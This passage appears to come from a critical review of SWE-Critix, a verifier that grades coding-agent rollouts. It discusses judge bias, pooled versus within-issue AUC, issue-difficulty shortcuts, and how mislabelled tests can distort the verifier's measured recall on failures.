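Collot and colleagues also show that when a judge estimates how often agents succeed, such errors multiply the true difference between two agents by r₁ + r₀ − 1, the same quantity that SWE-Critix was trained to raise. For the final model, this factor is 0.49, so if two agents really pass 60% and 70% of the time, SWE-Critix would estimate about 65.5% and 70.4%.

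### Judging the rollout or judging the issue

Balanced accuracy corrects for the class ratio but not for the difficulty of the issues. For a verifier that answers only YES or NO, it equals the pooled AUC, with ties counted as one half. The final model's balanced accuracy of 74.7% is therefore a pooled AUC of 0.747, which the same shortcut could inflate.

A rule that answers YES for every issue the agent ever solved and NO for the rest would have an accuracy of about 90% and a balanced accuracy of about 88% on all of CoderForge-Preview. That is better than SWE-Critix on its test set, and the rule doesn't read any rollouts. On mixed issues it would always answer YES, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. No real verifier could apply this rule, because it requires knowing the outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a fairer version on the Nebius collection, using half of an issue's attempts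 to predict the other half, and got a pooled AUC of 0.97.

Predictors that don't use past outcomes do much worse. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a pooled AUC of 0.616 on the Nebius collection using the issue text and repository name. SWE-Critix is well above that, which suggests it also learned something from the rollouts. The comparison is loose because the test sets differ and a 30-billion-parameter language model can probably judge an issue's difficulty better than a simple classifier can. Hu and Chong also split their data by issue, so the same repository can appear in both training and testing, and R2E-Gym has only nine repositories.

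In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) recommend reporting within-issue AUC beside the pooled figure, along with the scores of predictors that never see the rollout. Hu and Chong report neither, and they don't test best-of-k. They have the data to do all three, since about 1,300 of their test issues should have both passing and failing rollouts. All their rollouts come from one agent, so SWE-Critix can't gain by recognising the stronger agent, as was possible in the OpenHands critic's evaluation.

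### The failures it accepts

The final model outputs YES for 36% of failed rollouts but NO for only 15% of passed ones. The class ratio in training is an unlikely cause, because a verifier trained on equal classes and tested on data with 66% passes should, if anything, output NO too often.

Hu and Chong suggest that failures are more varied than successes and can have subtle signs, but they haven't tested either idea. The second is plausible because a wrong fix often looks finished when the agent's own tests pass, while a correct fix seldom looks broken. Their filter probably makes the remaining failures harder to detect on average, since about 72% of the rollouts it removed were failures, and a missing code change is about the easiest sign of failure to spot. A verifier credited with catching these cases would have higher recall.

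Wrong grades could have the same effect. Suppose that SWE-Critix really recognises 75% of failures, but that 18% of the rollouts marked as failures are correct. It would answer NO to about 15% of those correct rollouts, so its measured recall would be

0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.64

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the tests. The makers of R2E-Gym found that, on most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests they examined distinguished correct code changes from incorrect ones. Some tests passed incorrect changes and failed correct ones. However, they never ran this check on the test suites that grade the rollouts. SWE-rebench's makers use a trained classifier to screen for tests that a correct solution can't pass.

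The results by source fit this explanation, though three sources are too few to establish it. The final model recognises 77% of failures on SWE-rebench, 61% on SWE-smith and 52% on R2E-Gym. Hu and Chong attribute the weak R2E-Gym results to having less data from that source. But SWE-rebench has about half as many rollouts as SWE-smith and a slightly higher balanced accuracy, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between sources.

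Measuring recall on failures separately for each type of issue would help decide between these explanations. If subtle mistakes are the main problem, recall should be lowest on mixed issues, where the agent could produce a correct fix. If the tests reject every correct solution to some issues, recall should be lowest on issues where no attempt passed.
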